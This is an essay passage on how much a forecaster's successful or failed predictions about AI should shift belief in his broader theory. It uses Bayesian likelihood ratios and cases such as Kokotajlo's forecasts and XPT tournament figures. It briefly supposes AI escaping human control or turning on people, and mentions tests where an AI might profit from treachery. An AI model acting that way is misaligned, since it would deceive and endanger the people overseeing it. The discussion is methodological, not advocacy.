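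Direct evidence against a theory can also offset the credit it gains from the person's success. In Roche and Shogenji's playing-card example, learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be a red jack, and learning that a card is a red jack makes it more likely to be a diamond, but a heart cannot be a diamond. Similarly, someone who expects AI to escape human control might correctly forecast a year without serious incidents. His success would be evidence of good judgment, but if a quiet year was less likely on his theory than on its rivals, the theory may end up less probable than before.

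### Did the forecast follow from the theory?

Which calculation to use depends on whether the forecaster would have made the same prediction if he had given up the theory but kept his other beliefs. If so, the success supports the theory only indirectly, by giving us more reason to trust him or whichever of his beliefs produced the forecast.

Most of Kokotajlo's successes are of this kind. He told Collier that he based some of his 2021 forecasts on work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, extending the trend towards larger models. He foresaw AI agents by asking what the obvious next step would be once models could write text well. Someone who expected AI to be harmless could have reasoned the same way.

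One forecast in his essay is more closely related to the theory. He wrote that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could seemingly profit from treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025. But confusing results are about as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is still close to 1.

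When a theory has several parts, confirming one part can make the whole theory more probable without making the other parts more probable. Suppose a scenario says that AI will improve quickly and then turn on people. A reader gives the first part a 50% chance and the second 20%, and thinks the two are independent, so she gives the whole scenario a 10% chance. Once she is certain that AI is improving quickly, the scenario's chance rises to 20%. Its author can fairly claim that it has become twice as probable, but the chance that AI will turn on people is still 20%.

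### Did rivals forecast the same?

Alan Musgrave proposed that a consequence of a theory should count as a novel prediction only if the best rival theory doesn't also imply it. Jarrett Leplin set a similar condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if two incompatible theories both lead us to expect a result, truth cannot explain both successes. At least one theory succeeded by luck, so the other may have too.

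People who disagree about AI's future often agree about the next few years. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors joined Kapoor and Narayanan to set out what both camps expect. Kapoor and his co-authors think AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 and behave much like a normal tool unless and until strong general AI arrives. If AI does reach the top of those benchmarks, both camps will have been right. They may deserve more credit than someone who expected AI to stall, but the result won't favor either camp over the other.

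A forecast on which the two camps differ would be much more informative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says that the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether AI will start to improve itself in an accelerating loop within two to ten years. Suppose one camp gave this an 80% chance and the other 10%. The likelihood ratio would be 8 in favor of the first camp if it happened, and 4.5 in favor of the second if it didn't.

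Some disagreements are hard to turn into a fair test. In the discussion that led to the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky named several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noted in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

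### Do people with equally good records reject the theory?

Suppose the reader finds a second forecaster with an equally good record who rejects the theory. If a reliable person's rejection counts against the theory as strongly as a reliable person's endorsement counts for it, the two opinions cancel out, and the theory's probability returns to 10%, where it was before she heard from either forecaster. The opinions still cancel out if both forecasters make five more correct forecasts. She would have to choose between the forecasters on other grounds, such as which one knows more about the subject.

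Readers face roughly this problem with two groups of accomplished forecasters, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Samotsvety team. The groups seem to disagree widely about AI risk, but they answered different questions, so it is hard to tell how wide the gap is. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter guessed that Samotsvety had spent longer on the subject and had more technical expertise. If so, those are good reasons to prefer Samotsvety's estimate, but they are not the same as a better forecasting record.

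A reader with no reason to favor one forecaster can use a group's median forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's median forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers were more accurate than individuals' forecasts by about one standard deviation. This is some reason to distrust an argument that rests on a single forecaster, however good. It doesn't show that the median is accurate about extinction, which none of those questions tested.

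### Failed forecasts and sceptics

If the forecaster in the first example had been wrong about the test scores, the likelihood ratio would have been one third, because a reliable forecaster had a 20% chance of failing and an unreliable one a 60% chance. The probability that he is reliable would have fallen from 30% to 12.5%, and the probability that his theory is true from 25% to 16%. However often he fails, doubts about his reliability alone can't lower the theory's probability below 10%, because an unreliable person's endorsement is no evidence against a theory.

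| How the forecast bears on the theory | Start | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the person, good carry-over | 25% | 33% | 16% |
| Through the person, poor carry-over | 16% | 19% | 12.5% |
| Through the person, but the reader's own assessment screens him off | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Directly | 25% | 40% | 10% |

The expected gains and losses in confidence have to balance. In the top row, the reader thought beforehand that a success had a 52% chance and a failure 48%. Averaging her two possible updated estimates, weighted by these chances, gives her original 25%. If she planned to raise her estimate after a success and leave it alone after a failure, she would expect to become more confident on average, and she would not really be testing anything.

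The table applies equally to a sceptic, such as one whose theory is that people will easily control advanced AI and who forecasts that models will keep making things up. If the reader makes the same assumptions about his reliability and how well it carries over, a successful forecast raises the probability she gives his theory from 25% to 33%, and a failed one lowers it to 16%. She may have good reason to use different numbers for different people, but she has to be able to defend the difference without mentioning which side they are on.

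Kokotajlo wrongly forecast that AI propaganda would split the internet. An admirer may say that this forecast was about politics and has little to do with whether AI will turn on people. That seems reasonable, and it puts the failure in the row for poor carry-over. By the same reasoning, LeCun's failed forecast about the object on the table belongs there too, since it wasn't about control either. The admirer also can't move Kokotajlo's correct forecasts about training runs to the row for good carry-over without explaining why they have more to do with AI's goals than propaganda does.

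The size of each step should depend on the forecast, not on who made it. It helps to settle the size before the result is known, as Christiano did for the Olympiad bet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favor. If he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favor. Either result would mainly test beliefs about when general AI will arrive, so the figures for poor carry-over are the appropriate ones for extinction risk.
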